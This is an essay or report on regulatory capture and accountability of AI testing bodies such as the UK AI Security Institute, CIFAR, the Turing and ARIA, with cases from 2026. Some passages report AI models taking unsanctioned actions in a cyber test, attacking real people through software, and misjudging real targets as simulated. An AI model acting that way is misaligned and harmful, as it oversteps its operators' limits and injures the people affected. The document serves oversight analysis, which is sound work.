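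The public interest is the hardest part to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested looking for it in the statutes that elected politicians have passed. AISI has no statute. The nearest substitute is its mandate, which ministers can rewrite whenever they like. If a company persuaded a minister to remove a subject from the mandate, AISI's work would still match the mandate, so anyone using it as the standard would miss the capture.

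Capture is also a matter of degree. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter write that it is "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional" and that compelling evidence no longer supports the older, more extreme diagnoses. They distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation at all, from weak capture, in which regulation still does some good but less than it should. An institute could soften some of its reports to please companies and still be worth having.

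### What is not capture

Cooperation with a company is not capture if the public also gains from it. OpenAI gave AISI a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its cyber safeguards, and the institute used it to produce an alarming public report. OpenAI presumably benefited from the testing too, but that doesn't mean AISI's work moved away from the public interest.

A tester and a company may also agree that a model is safe because the evidence supports that conclusion. One can check for capture by looking at whether the tester's view changes when the evidence does, or whether the tester reaches similar conclusions about a company it has no relationship with.

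Pressure from ministers can be just as damaging as capture by industry. Peter Kyle, as a minister, told the Alan Turing Institute to concentrate on defence. This would have been capture if defence companies had lobbied him for the change and the public had lost by it, but nobody has produced evidence of that. The two problems need different remedies, because more public funding protects a body from companies but can make it more dependent on ministers.

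### Interviews about industry influence

The most detailed study of capture in AI policy is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). It draws on 17 interviews about industry influence on US policy, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, held in January and February 2024. Thirteen interviewees worked in American government, research or civil society, three at EU think tanks and one at a British think tank. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

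| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers who then influence policy | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing them selectively | 9 |
| Status | Using technical or social prestige | 7 |
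| Media capture | Influencing policy through the press | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think US AI policy was already captured, though many worried about how much influence industry had. The majority feared that this influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy against competitors, which was Stigler's main concern. One of the three thought developers were not yet trying to do this because they had not successfully commercialised their products, which they have since done.

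The study is good evidence of what informed outsiders were worried about. It can't show how often a channel changes policy, because most of the interviewees were not able to see decisions being made. The interviewer also showed them a list of channels before asking which were most relevant, so they may have named some they would not have raised unprompted. They were also discussing policy in general, when the American safety institute had only just started.

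The interviewees also disagreed about what the public interest was. They named 14 goals for AI regulation, and only harm prevention came up in most interviews. Two people could therefore agree on what a company had done and still disagree about whether it was capture.

Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from individual cases. These cases are more useful for judging the research bodies because they show what happened when an institute or official had something to lose.

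### Dependence on voluntary access

Voluntary access might make testers cautious about publishing findings that could end it. Suppose each future round of tests is worth v to an institute, discounted by a factor of δ for each round it has to wait. An institute that lost access for good would then lose δv + δ²v + δ³v and so on, which adds up to δv/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.9, the loss equals the value of nine rounds. Publishing a finding that was certain to end access would be justified only if the finding were worth more than that. If the chance of losing access were one in ten, the finding would need to be worth more than 0.9 of a round.

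Staying silent also makes tests less valuable, because the public never hears the bad news. Suppose an institute that always softens its reports gets only a fraction q of the value v of each round, while one that always publishes gets the full v but has a one in ten chance of losing access after every round. Counting the current round, the first institute's work is worth 10qv in total and the second's about 5.3v. Softening the reports is then better unless it destroys almost half the value of each round.

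The strongest reason to worry about voluntary access is that even honest testers could reason this way. They might believe that a quiet warning to the company and to ministers achieves most of what a public report would, and that keeping access protects more people in the long run.

However, the example may exaggerate the danger. A company that withdrew after a critical report would lose free expert testing and some political goodwill, and people would notice the timing. AISI also tests models from several developers, so losing one developer would not end its work.

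The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* of 4 August 2026 described a July cyber test that went wrong, in which OpenAI and Anthropic models took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Four weeks later Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, the first time, according to ITPro, that it had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. This at first looked like the kind of reprisal that testers might fear.

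*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) soon offered a different explanation, citing a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first. Anthropic had also written in its launch announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to give more partners access. OpenAI's models were also involved in the July incident, but OpenAI did not withhold GPT-6 Astra. Reprisal therefore seems unlikely, though Anthropic declined to comment.

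This pressure came from a foreign government. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes British fears that only Washington would get to review frontier AI. The Trump administration then reversed its request, according to a Telegraph story summarised in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, confirmed on 12 October that AISI would keep its early access. But *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

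An institute that expects to lose access soon anyway has less to lose by publishing, because future rounds count for less. At a discount factor of δ = 0.5, the loss from permanent exclusion equals the value of only one round of access. An institute is most tempted to stay silent when access is valuable and seems likely to last as long as the company is happy.

Eleven days after Narayan's announcement, AISI published another unwelcome paper about Anthropic. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examined the model's attempt during the July test to attack real people through the software they relied on. In simulated repeats of the test, Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found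 similar behaviour in other companies' models but wrote that the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

The October paper is better evidence of AISI's candour than the August report. The August report covered an incident that would have been hard to keep secret, because real people had been attacked from AISI's own systems. AISI had more choice about the October paper, a detailed study naming one company's model, and published it just after a dispute over access to that company's next model. Still, both publications concern a single incident. Nobody outside government can count the reports that AISI wrote but did not publish, or tell whether it withheld them for security or to please a company.

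A dispute over a private evaluator's report shows that a company can allow an unwelcome conclusion to appear but withhold the evidence. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as developers had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic removed some material from the public report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish operations, told a House of Commons committee in the letter *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify but declined to give the committee the full text.

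The committee's chair replied the same day, 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). Byrne asked for the full report in confidence by 11 December, arguing that a reason not to publish something did not justify withholding it from Parliament. The redactions may well be justified, since details that speed up AI research could be dangerous as well as valuable. But METR's readers have to trust Anthropic, the subject of the report, on this.

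### Staff who move between public bodies and companies

Britain's clearest recent conflict of interest arose at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science and is not an AI safety institute. Its founding chair, Matt Clifford, had advised the prime minister on AI and written the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. In September 2026 he joined Anthropic as managing director of international affairs and planned to remain ARIA's chair. The new job made him responsible for Anthropic's dealings with governments outside North America.

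Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan two days after the announcement. In the letter, published as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah called this a "clear conflict of interest", because much of the research that ARIA funds involves AI. She asked:

- how the government had protected confidence in ARIA's independence
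- what assessment it had made before agreeing to the arrangement
- what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic
- whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal, meaning that a person stays out of particular decisions

Clifford resigned before the government answered. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reports his explanation that he did not want the job to distract from ARIA's work, and Onwurah's view that questions remained. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) notes that the known facts fit both accounts.

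The science minister, Chris McDonald, replied to Onwurah on 18 September. According to McDonald (2026), officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and assessed the conflict under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies. In August they agreed that he would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, with safeguards on the information he received as chair. The department's interim permanent secretary approved these terms.

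Clifford was to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. McDonald listed tighter rules for that period. Clifford had to avoid decisions that could affect the wider AI sector in Anthropic's favour. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald also asked officials to look for ways to strengthen how they handle such conflicts.

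The reply describes the safeguards reasonably well but omits the assessment's findings. It also does not answer Onwurah's last question, about when a conflict becomes too serious for recusal. The case suggests that this depends on how much of the role the conflict affects. A board member with a narrow conflict can leave the room for one item, but a chair whose employer could benefit from a large share of the agency's work would have to leave so often that someone else would be doing the job.

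There is no public evidence that ARIA changed a funding decision in Anthropic's favour, so the case fails the stricter test of capture. It was still a serious conflict of interest, which is a reason to act before any harm occurs. The case also shows that independence from ministers does not protect a body from industry. ARIA has its own act of Parliament and considerable freedom from ministers, but officials and MPs had to deal with its chair's new job.

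Other moves have had more visible political effects. Wei and colleagues mention Cédric O, a former high-level French official known for criticising the technology industry. After co-founding the AI company Mistral, he lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. The study's interviewees disagreed about how much such moves mattered in the United States, and some expected the problem to grow once there were rules that could cost a company a lot of money, depending on how they were interpreted.

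The usual defence of hiring from industry is that public bodies need people who know how companies build AI, and most of those people have worked for the companies. AISI could hardly have hired its early leaders without recruiting from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Yeon-Koo Che argued in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (1995) that the prospect of an industry job can encourage regulators to build up expertise that companies will later pay for, so it may not make testers lenient. An AI company might especially want to hire the person who broke its safeguards. The argument is weaker for managers and policy officials, whom companies may value more for their contacts.

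### Industry income

About half the revenue of Canada's three AI institutes comes from outside the federal government. According to ISED, the share is 47 percent for Amii, 53 percent for Mila and 52 percent for the Vector Institute. These figures include provincial money and fees for services as well as industry funding, and ISED does not break them down, so they don't show how much industry contributes.

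The ministry wanted the institutes to raise this money and set each a target of 50 percent of its income. A government that asks a research body to find half its income elsewhere is partly responsible if the body then gives more attention to companies.

The institutes can reply that helping companies use AI is part of their job. ISED's review drew on surveys sent to 674 of their industry partners, so the institutes work with many firms and probably do not depend on any one for most of their income. Many partners want training or advice on using AI and have no frontier model to test. But the number of partners does not show how much each one pays, and a few large contributors could still matter a great deal.

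The risk of capture depends on the task. An institute that helps a mining company inspect its equipment has little reason to mislead the public about that work. If the same institute judged the safety of a model made by one of its largest funders, it would have a direct conflict of interest. Canada should therefore worry more about industry income if it gives the institutes a larger role in testing.

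Funding can also influence which subjects researchers choose. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues described universities that relied on companies for grants and for the computing power needed to study large models. One suggested that companies could support academics who already agreed with them, without having to change anyone's mind. The field as a whole might then lean towards the companies' interests even if every paper were honest, and checking papers one by one would not reveal the bias.

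Industry money does not always prevent research that the industry dislikes. The Health Effects Institute, an American body that studies air pollution, gets its money from the US environmental regulator and vehicle manufacturers. In 2000 it published a reanalysis that broadly confirmed two studies linking fine particles to early death, a result that went against the manufacturers' interests. The institute keeps its funders away from the committees that oversee and review its research. Having a public funder as well as industrial ones probably also helps protect its independence.

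### A shared outlook

Testers and company researchers often come from the same universities, know the same people and worry about the same risks. An institute could therefore end up working on the companies' preferred questions without anyone asking it to.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, see this as a problem for AI evaluation in general. They cite a study on "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and company employees and the risk of an intellectual "monoculture". They argue that a focus on catastrophic risks from frontier models puts the developers' agenda ahead of more common harms, such as those from AI that screens job applicants. Their example is a draft bill from Anthropic that would let the government act only against an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as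 an attack or loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

This criticism applies to AISI to some extent. Several of its early leaders came from frontier companies, and its mandate has shifted from everyday harms towards security. But the institute also studies political persuasion and emotional dependence on AI, which companies have little reason to publicise. Many people with no connection to the companies also worry about catastrophic risks, and AISI's test results in 2026 gave them good reason to. The critics also have interests, since Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that could gain from a wider market for evaluation.

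Under the stricter test, a shared outlook counts as capture only if the industry did something to create or exploit it and the public lost as a result. That could happen if, for example, companies paid for the training of most evaluators or promoted only experts who shared their views. In the 2024 study, none of the interviewees thought policymakers identified with the AI industry in the way some researchers believe financial regulators identified with banks. Without evidence of both industry action and resulting public loss, a shared outlook is more accurately called a bias. It may still be worth correcting, for instance by hiring people from medicine, consumer protection or labour research.

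### Comparing the safeguards

No single safeguard deals with all four channels.

| Safeguard | Where it helps | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off periods before officials can join a company | Officials who might favour a future employer | Makes recruitment harder; does not deal with someone who holds both jobs at once |
| Public funding | Bodies that would otherwise need company money | Can increase dependence on ministers |
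| A legal right to test models | Testers who fear losing access | Needs legislation; does not affect staff moves or shared outlook |
| Several evaluators | Errors or favouritism by one body | Companies may choose the most lenient one; weaker if all the evaluators think alike |

British rules can already restrict the jobs that senior officials take for up to two years after they leave. Many researchers would refuse to join AISI if a long ban kept them from returning to industry afterwards. A narrower rule would ban former staff only from lobbying the government or handling their new employer's dealings with AISI. For people moving in the other direction, Kalkar and colleagues support barring evaluators from assessing any company in which they or their close family hold shares. This would matter at AISI because people who leave AI companies often keep shares worth far more than a public salary.

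### Private evaluators and who chooses them

Several American states want a market of evaluators rather than one public body. An independent verification organisation (IVO) would be a licensed private body that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations apply to become IVOs, but it does not require any company to use one. An Illinois law requires large frontier developers to have an annual audit from 2028, carried out by competent auditors who are financially independent of them. A bill in the US Congress would require the largest developers to have a licensed IVO assess them every six months.

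AI companies decide whether to invite outside evaluators, and often choose and pay them. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and could try another agency if the first did not give them the top rating. Agencies that wanted repeat business therefore had a reason to be generous, and many risky securities received top ratings.

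A company can benefit from shopping around for evaluators even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each one has a 10 percent chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, and their mistakes are independent. If the company hires five and publishes only the most favorable result, the chance of at least one wrong pass is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. If it has to publish all five, the chance that every evaluator wrongly passes the model is one in 100,000. Using several evaluators is therefore a safeguard only if the company cannot hide unfavorable results. Evaluators with a shared outlook will tend to make the same mistakes, so publishing all the results would protect less than this calculation suggests.

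Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay compulsory fees into a common fund, whose administrator would choose, assign and pay the evaluators. Neither companies nor evaluators would help run the fund. Evaluators could not sell a company advice on fixing the problems they found. A second panel would review disputed findings.

There is good evidence for this approach from pollution auditing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely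 that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not prove that assigning the auditors would have been enough by itself. AI is also harder to audit than factory emissions. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and accepted ways to measure emissions, whereas AI evaluators still disagree about which tests predict real harm. A second evaluator who repeats a poor test may get the same misleading result.

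The common fund would create new targets for capture, because companies could lobby the body that licenses evaluators or sets the fees. American drug companies, for example, pay fees that fund the government's review of their products, and the regulator negotiates with the industry before Congress renews the system every five years. But compulsory fees give a single company less influence than a contract it can cancel.

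State institutes have an advantage here because they do not need companies as customers. A public body such as AISI or CAISI could repeat a random sample of private evaluations, much as the researchers did in Gujarat, without testing every model itself. It would need the same access as the private evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators "employee-like" privileges, but Kalkar and colleagues report that there are already tensions over what those evaluators may publish.

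## Accountability for work done at arm's length

A public institute that rechecks private evaluators also needs someone to check its own work. This is usually called accountability, a word people stretch to cover openness, efficiency, fairness and good manners. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives a narrower definition that is easier to test. Under it, a person or organisation (the actor) is accountable if it must explain and defend what it has done to somebody else (the forum), who can question it and judge its answers. That judgement must also be able to have consequences for the actor.

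The forum that an actor answers to can be a minister, a court, an audit office or a parliamentary committee. Consequences can be as informal as having to defend a failure on television, and the forum doesn't have to impose them itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste but usually leaves it to parliament to pressure the minister. Still, Bovens argues that some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

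Publishing information makes a body transparent but does not oblige it to explain its choices. Anyone could read AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but readers had no right to know why AISI had left something out. Publication helps an accountability forum do its job without replacing it.

Control means telling a body in advance what to do. Peter Kyle tried to control the Alan Turing Institute when he told it to put defence first. If he had asked the trustees to justify research they had already paid for, he would have been holding them to account. The two are hard to separate in practice, because people who expect awkward questions later change how they behave now, and because a funder's review of past work often ends with instructions for the future.

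### Who can question each body

| Who answers | To whom | What the forum can demand | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR | The industry ministry, ISED | Progress reports, financial records, help with programme reviews | Withhold or recover money, change the terms, decline to renew |
| The Turing's executives | The trustees | Anything the institute holds | Replace the chief executive, change the strategy |
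| The Turing's trustees | The members: five universities and a research council | Accounts and reports | Remove trustees, close the institute |
| The Turing's trustees | The Charity Commission | Documents and explanations | Give guidance or warnings, open an inquiry, remove trustees after serious misconduct |
| The Turing | UKRI, its main funder | Reports on the grant, evidence for reviews | Attach conditions, reduce or end funding |
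| AISI | The minister for AI | Anything the institute holds | Change its mandate, budget or leadership |
| The minister for AI | The House of Commons | Answers, documents, witnesses | Criticise in public, or in the extreme case bring down the government |

CIFAR receives its AI money as a "contribution", so under Canadian federal policy it has to meet performance conditions, report on its spending and accept audits. The recipient of a "grant" has to qualify for the money but does not normally have to account for it afterwards.

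ISED can stop paying CIFAR, but this threat is difficult to use because professors and students would suffer long before CIFAR's managers did. Reviews more often lead to recommendations. ISED's *Summary of the Evaluation of Innovation, Science and Economic Development (ISED) Canada* lists two from the review of 2016 to 2021. The first was for ISED and CIFAR to make the data on publications more rigorous, for instance by checking abnormal values. The second was for ISED to work with CIFAR to open its research programmes to more people from under-represented groups.

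The Turing answers to the most forums, and each judges something different. The Charity Commission looks at whether trustees have met their legal duties, and UKRI looks at whether its grant is good value. Having several forums does not guarantee that any will take up a particular complaint. UKRI passed an anonymous complaint back to the Turing, and employees later went to the Charity Commission.

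AISI answers to the minister, who answers to Parliament. Under long-standing government guidance, the Osmotherly Rules, civil servants who give evidence to a committee speak on behalf of their ministers. AISI's director therefore gives MPs the minister's account, even when they ask about the institute's own tests. The main exception is the permanent secretary, who as accounting officer is personally responsible to Parliament for the department's spending.

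Ministers can also explain themselves in a written statement, which MPs cannot question at the time. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to the House on 7 September 2026, described incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI in which AI agents had taken consequential actions beyond what their operators intended. AISI had published its own account nearly five weeks earlier.

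MPs can follow up with written questions, but the answers often contain little detail. In *Artificial Intelligence: National Security*, an answer from March 2026, Narayan described AISI's purpose in general terms and gave no results.

### Freedom of information and national audit

Britain's Freedom of Information Act covers every government department, so it applied to AISI when it was in DSIT and still applies now that it is in the Cabinet Office. But the Act has exemptions for national security, information from the intelligence agencies, material that companies supply in confidence, and commercial interests. Together, these could cover most of what an outsider would want to know about an unpublished model test.

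The Act also covers companies whose members are all public authorities. Each of the Turing's members counts as a public authority, so the institute should fall under the Act despite being a charity. CIFAR does not fall under Canada's Access to Information Act, which applies to federal departments, agencies and state-owned corporations. Canadians can ask the ministry, ISED, for its records on CIFAR, including reports CIFAR has filed, although ISED can withhold confidential business information. They cannot use the Canadian Act to see how CIFAR discussed a nominee for a research chair, unless CIFAR sent ISED the papers recording that discussion.

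If an organisation has received large federal sums, Canada's Auditor General may inquire into whether it has kept to its funding agreement and used the money economically. CIFAR has received more than enough federal money to be subject to such an inquiry.

In Britain, the National Audit Office audits the accounts of AISI's parent department and can study whether the institute gives value for money. But AISI's £60 million a year is a small item for an auditor that covers all of central government, so the institute may wait a long time for a study of its own.

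A private firm audits the Turing's accounts. The NAO scrutinises the institute mainly through UKRI, whose accounts it audits. The Commons Committee of Public Accounts provides the next level of scrutiny. It reported on UKRI in July 2025, the government replied that October, and UKRI's chief executive was still writing to the committee about the report in February 2026, according to UK Parliament's *UK Research and Innovation* page. This process works well for holding a funder to its promises, but it is far too slow to settle a dispute like the one over Kyle's letter.

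| Body | Freedom-of-information law | National auditor |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR | Only through records held by the ministry | Yes, for its use of federal money |
| Turing | Yes, because of who its members are | Mainly through UKRI |
| AISI | Yes, with wide exemptions | Yes, as part of its department |

Legal distance from ministers is a poor guide to how accountable a body is. ARIA, the British research funder whose chair took a job at Anthropic, is a public body with its own act of Parliament. The National Audit Office audits it, but Parliament exempted it from the Freedom of Information Act, partly to spare a small agency the work of answering requests. As a result, ARIA is less open to members of the public than a nearby charity.

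### A gap between good reports in Canada

Canada's AI strategy shows that holding each participant accountable can still miss a problem. In the second phase, CIFAR and the other delivery partners largely met their reporting duties, but ISED's evaluators found weak coordination across the strategy.

Each contribution agreement covers one partner's share of the work. CIFAR can show how many chairs it has filled, and an industrial cluster can list the projects it has paid for. Neither has to show that the chairs' research helps the projects, or that two partners are not paying for the same thing. More frequent reports from each partner would therefore have done little to fix the problem.

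ISED had kept coordination for itself, so it was the actor for that task, although it was used to being the forum in its dealings with the partners. To their credit, its own evaluators found the fault, but internal evaluators can only recommend changes to colleagues. The outside forums for a ministry are Parliament and the Auditor General.

Political theorists call it "the problem of many hands" when so many people contribute to a failure that nobody can say who is responsible. Canada's case was easier because the responsible ministry, ISED, was known. But ISED did not regularly have to explain to anyone outside the ministry how the parts of the strategy fitted together. An annual report on the whole strategy, with a named official answering a parliamentary committee's questions about it, would create that obligation at little cost.

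### Which MPs examine AISI?

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee examined AISI as part of DSIT before AISI moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026. It was unclear for weeks where DSIT's other teams would go. In August the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, complained that the distribution of DSIT's teams "remains unconfirmed" by ministers, according to Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026).

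Since the Commons rearranged its committees in September, AISI has been in neither the science committee's remit nor the business committee's. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) reports that the science committee kept only the Government Office for Science in its official remit. The business committee became the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) Committee, which covers the enlarged department of the same name and its associated bodies.

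The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee (PACAC) covers the Cabinet Office. The Institute for Government classes it as "cross-cutting", meaning that it follows a theme across departments. Under its standing order, as given in the House of Commons' *Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee* (2022), its remit includes the quality and standards of administration in civil service departments. In December 2025 it questioned the Cabinet Office's minister and permanent secretary about the department's work. On paper, PACAC therefore has the best claim to scrutinise AISI. But it does not appear to have held a hearing on the institute since the move, and its members usually deal with the constitution and the civil service.

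In practice the BIST Committee has taken on the job. It questioned Narayan on 8 July, in the last session of the inquiry recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), and asked that month to meet AISI. On 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained in a letter to AISI's director, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI had then proposed a date in the party conference recess, when the committee's members would be away.

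The Whitehall reorganisation may explain some of the delay. But AISI was outside this committee's remit before and after the reorganisation, so AISI had less reason to hurry than it would have had with the committee that oversees it.

The director, Henry de Zoete, appeared on 13 October. The session seems to have been well planned, judging by the witness list in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). MPs first heard from outside researchers, including Geoffrey Irving, a former research director at AISI who no longer had to speak for a minister. They then heard from policy executives at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. De Zoete was on the last panel with the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary and a senior official from the business department, so the committee could put the earlier evidence to all three.

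Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told the House that Britain was home to "the world's leading AI Security Institute" and announced new measures on cyber defence and AI incidents. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee held a hearing the next day. According to its chair, Liam Byrne, senior officials admitted there that the government had still not decided how or when it would act on AI safety. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) includes Byrne's comment and the committee's promise to keep the inquiry open and return to unanswered questions.

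Five weeks later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which praises AISI's work and identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The committee concluded that the government, "accountable to Parliament", must decide which risks society should accept. The report's opening page still describes the committee's task as examining the business and science department, which does not run AISI.

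This has worked so far partly because Narayan is a minister in both departments, so the committee can treat him as one of its own ministers. In a letter of 23 September, Narayan (2026) also welcomed the committee's plan for a hearing and agreed that AI deserved "serious scrutiny". A later reshuffle could split the two posts or bring in a less cooperative minister. MPs' access to AISI would then depend largely on goodwill, much as AISI's access to models does.

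The Commons could fix this by adding AISI to one committee's remit, and committees can already hold joint hearings. Secret results are a harder problem because departmental committees do not routinely see classified material. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee does, but it mainly oversees the intelligence agencies and would probably need the government's agreement to examine AISI.

### Does accountability reduce independence?

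Scientists sometimes object that each new overseer reduces their freedom. Whether it does depends largely on what the overseer can punish.

Suppose a tester believes a model is dangerous with probability p, and missing a real danger does 10 times as much harm as a false alarm. Counting a false alarm as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 1 − p from raising the alarm and 10p from staying quiet. The tester should therefore raise the alarm whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9 percent.

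Now suppose a minister dislikes alarms and adds a penalty of 4 to every one the tester raises. The tester then raises the alarm only when 5 − p is less than 10p, which means when p is above about 45 percent. A model with a 30 percent chance of being dangerous would pass without an alarm, because the tester is now trading off the danger against the minister's punishment.

If a forum punishes careless work regardless of its conclusion, it adds the same penalty to both choices, so the threshold stays at 9 percent. The tester also has a reason to be more careful.

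But the forum also has to be fair about which work it examines. Suppose the time and worry of a review amount to a loss of 5 for the tester, and the forum reviews 80 percent of alarms but only 10 percent of reassuring reports. The expected loss from review is then 4 for an alarm and 0.5 for a reassuring report, and the threshold rises to about 41 percent. That is almost as bad as the minister's penalty, even if every review is neutral. Examining all reports, or a random sample, removes the bias.

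Experimental evidence supports the distinction. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, reviewed studies of people who knew they would have to justify their judgements. People tended to think more carefully if they learned this before making up their minds, did not know what their audience thought, and expected it to care about accuracy and how they had reached their view. When they knew the audience's opinion, they often shifted their own views towards it. Most of these were laboratory studies of individuals, so they are only suggestive about institutes.

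British law already limits auditors in a similar way. The National Audit Act 1983 lets the head of the National Audit Office examine how economically, efficiently and effectively a department has used its resources, but not question the merits of its policy objectives. An auditor could criticise AISI for paying too much for computing power, but ministers would decide whether it should be testing for biological risks at all.

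The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces Britain's official economic forecasts, combines strong accountability with legal protection for its conclusions. Its statute gives it complete discretion over how it does its work, but it must send its reports to Parliament, and the Commons Treasury Committee must consent to the appointment of its chair. In December 2025 the chair, Richard Hughes, resigned after the OBR accidentally published its budget forecast online before the chancellor's speech. His resignation was a severe consequence for a procedural failure, and it left the forecast unchanged.

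By this standard, ISED's request for better publication data did not reduce CIFAR's independence, since CIFAR could still choose its researchers. The recommendation on under-represented groups was closer to control because it concerned who should take part, though it set no quota. UKRI's panel went much further with the Turing, reviewing its past work and then recommending a core mission, so accountability to a funder did reduce the trustees' freedom.

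The risk to AISI's independence comes from the minister, the most powerful of those it answers to, who can hold back a report or change its mandate. MPs and auditors cannot alter a test result, and their questions could even protect one, because a minister who had suppressed it would have to explain why. They would need to know that the result existed, so AISI could give a committee a confidential list of every completed evaluation, including unpublished ones.

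Legislation could make that list compulsory. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes an earlier promise to put AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. The same legislation could name the committee AISI answers to and, as with the OBR, leave responsibility for the findings with the people who did the tests.

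## The line between testing a model and deciding its release

A statute protecting AISI's findings would still have to settle who acts on them. In Britain today, the company that built the model does. AISI's testers found that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into their hardest network in every run, but they had no say in whether OpenAI should sell it.

### Assessing a risk and accepting it

The standard account of this division comes from *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), a report on toxic chemicals by the US National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science. The council defines risk assessment as using the available facts to estimate how much harm something may do, and risk management as choosing what to do about it, taking into account costs, benefits, law and politics. Risk acceptance, or deciding that a level of danger is tolerable, is part of risk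 management.

The council divided assessment into four steps, which carry over to AI fairly well.

| Step | For a chemical | For a model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Can it cause cancer? | Can it help with a serious attack? |
| Dose-response | How does the risk rise with the dose? | How much more harm can someone do with more skill, time or computing power? |
| Exposure | How many people encounter it, and how much of it? | Who can use the model, and with which safeguards on? |
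| Risk characterisation | How many extra cancers, with what uncertainty? | How much extra harm overall, with what uncertainty? |

AISI's tests mostly measure hazard. The result on the Zero Energy network provides little evidence about exposure, because the testers had turned the safeguards off and nobody was defending the network. A minister would need much more than this result for a complete risk assessment.

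Before the 1983 report, Congress had wanted to know whether one central body should assess risks for all the regulators. The council's committee advised against it. It wanted each agency to keep assessment and decision-making distinct while the people doing them went on talking to each other. The report is sometimes cited as a reason to put assessors and decision-makers in different organisations, though its recommendation was closer to the opposite. The European Union later did separate them. After the BSE ("mad cow") crisis, it set up the European Food Safety Authority in 2002 to assess risks and left the decisions to the Commission and the member states.

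Some philosophers doubt that assessors can keep value judgements out of their work. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that whether evidence is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Heather Douglas described a practical case in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), in which several teams of pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers to find out whether dioxin caused cancer and counted different numbers of tumours. Some slides were borderline, and a pathologist who worries more about missing a carcinogen than about needless regulation has a reason to call those slides malignant.

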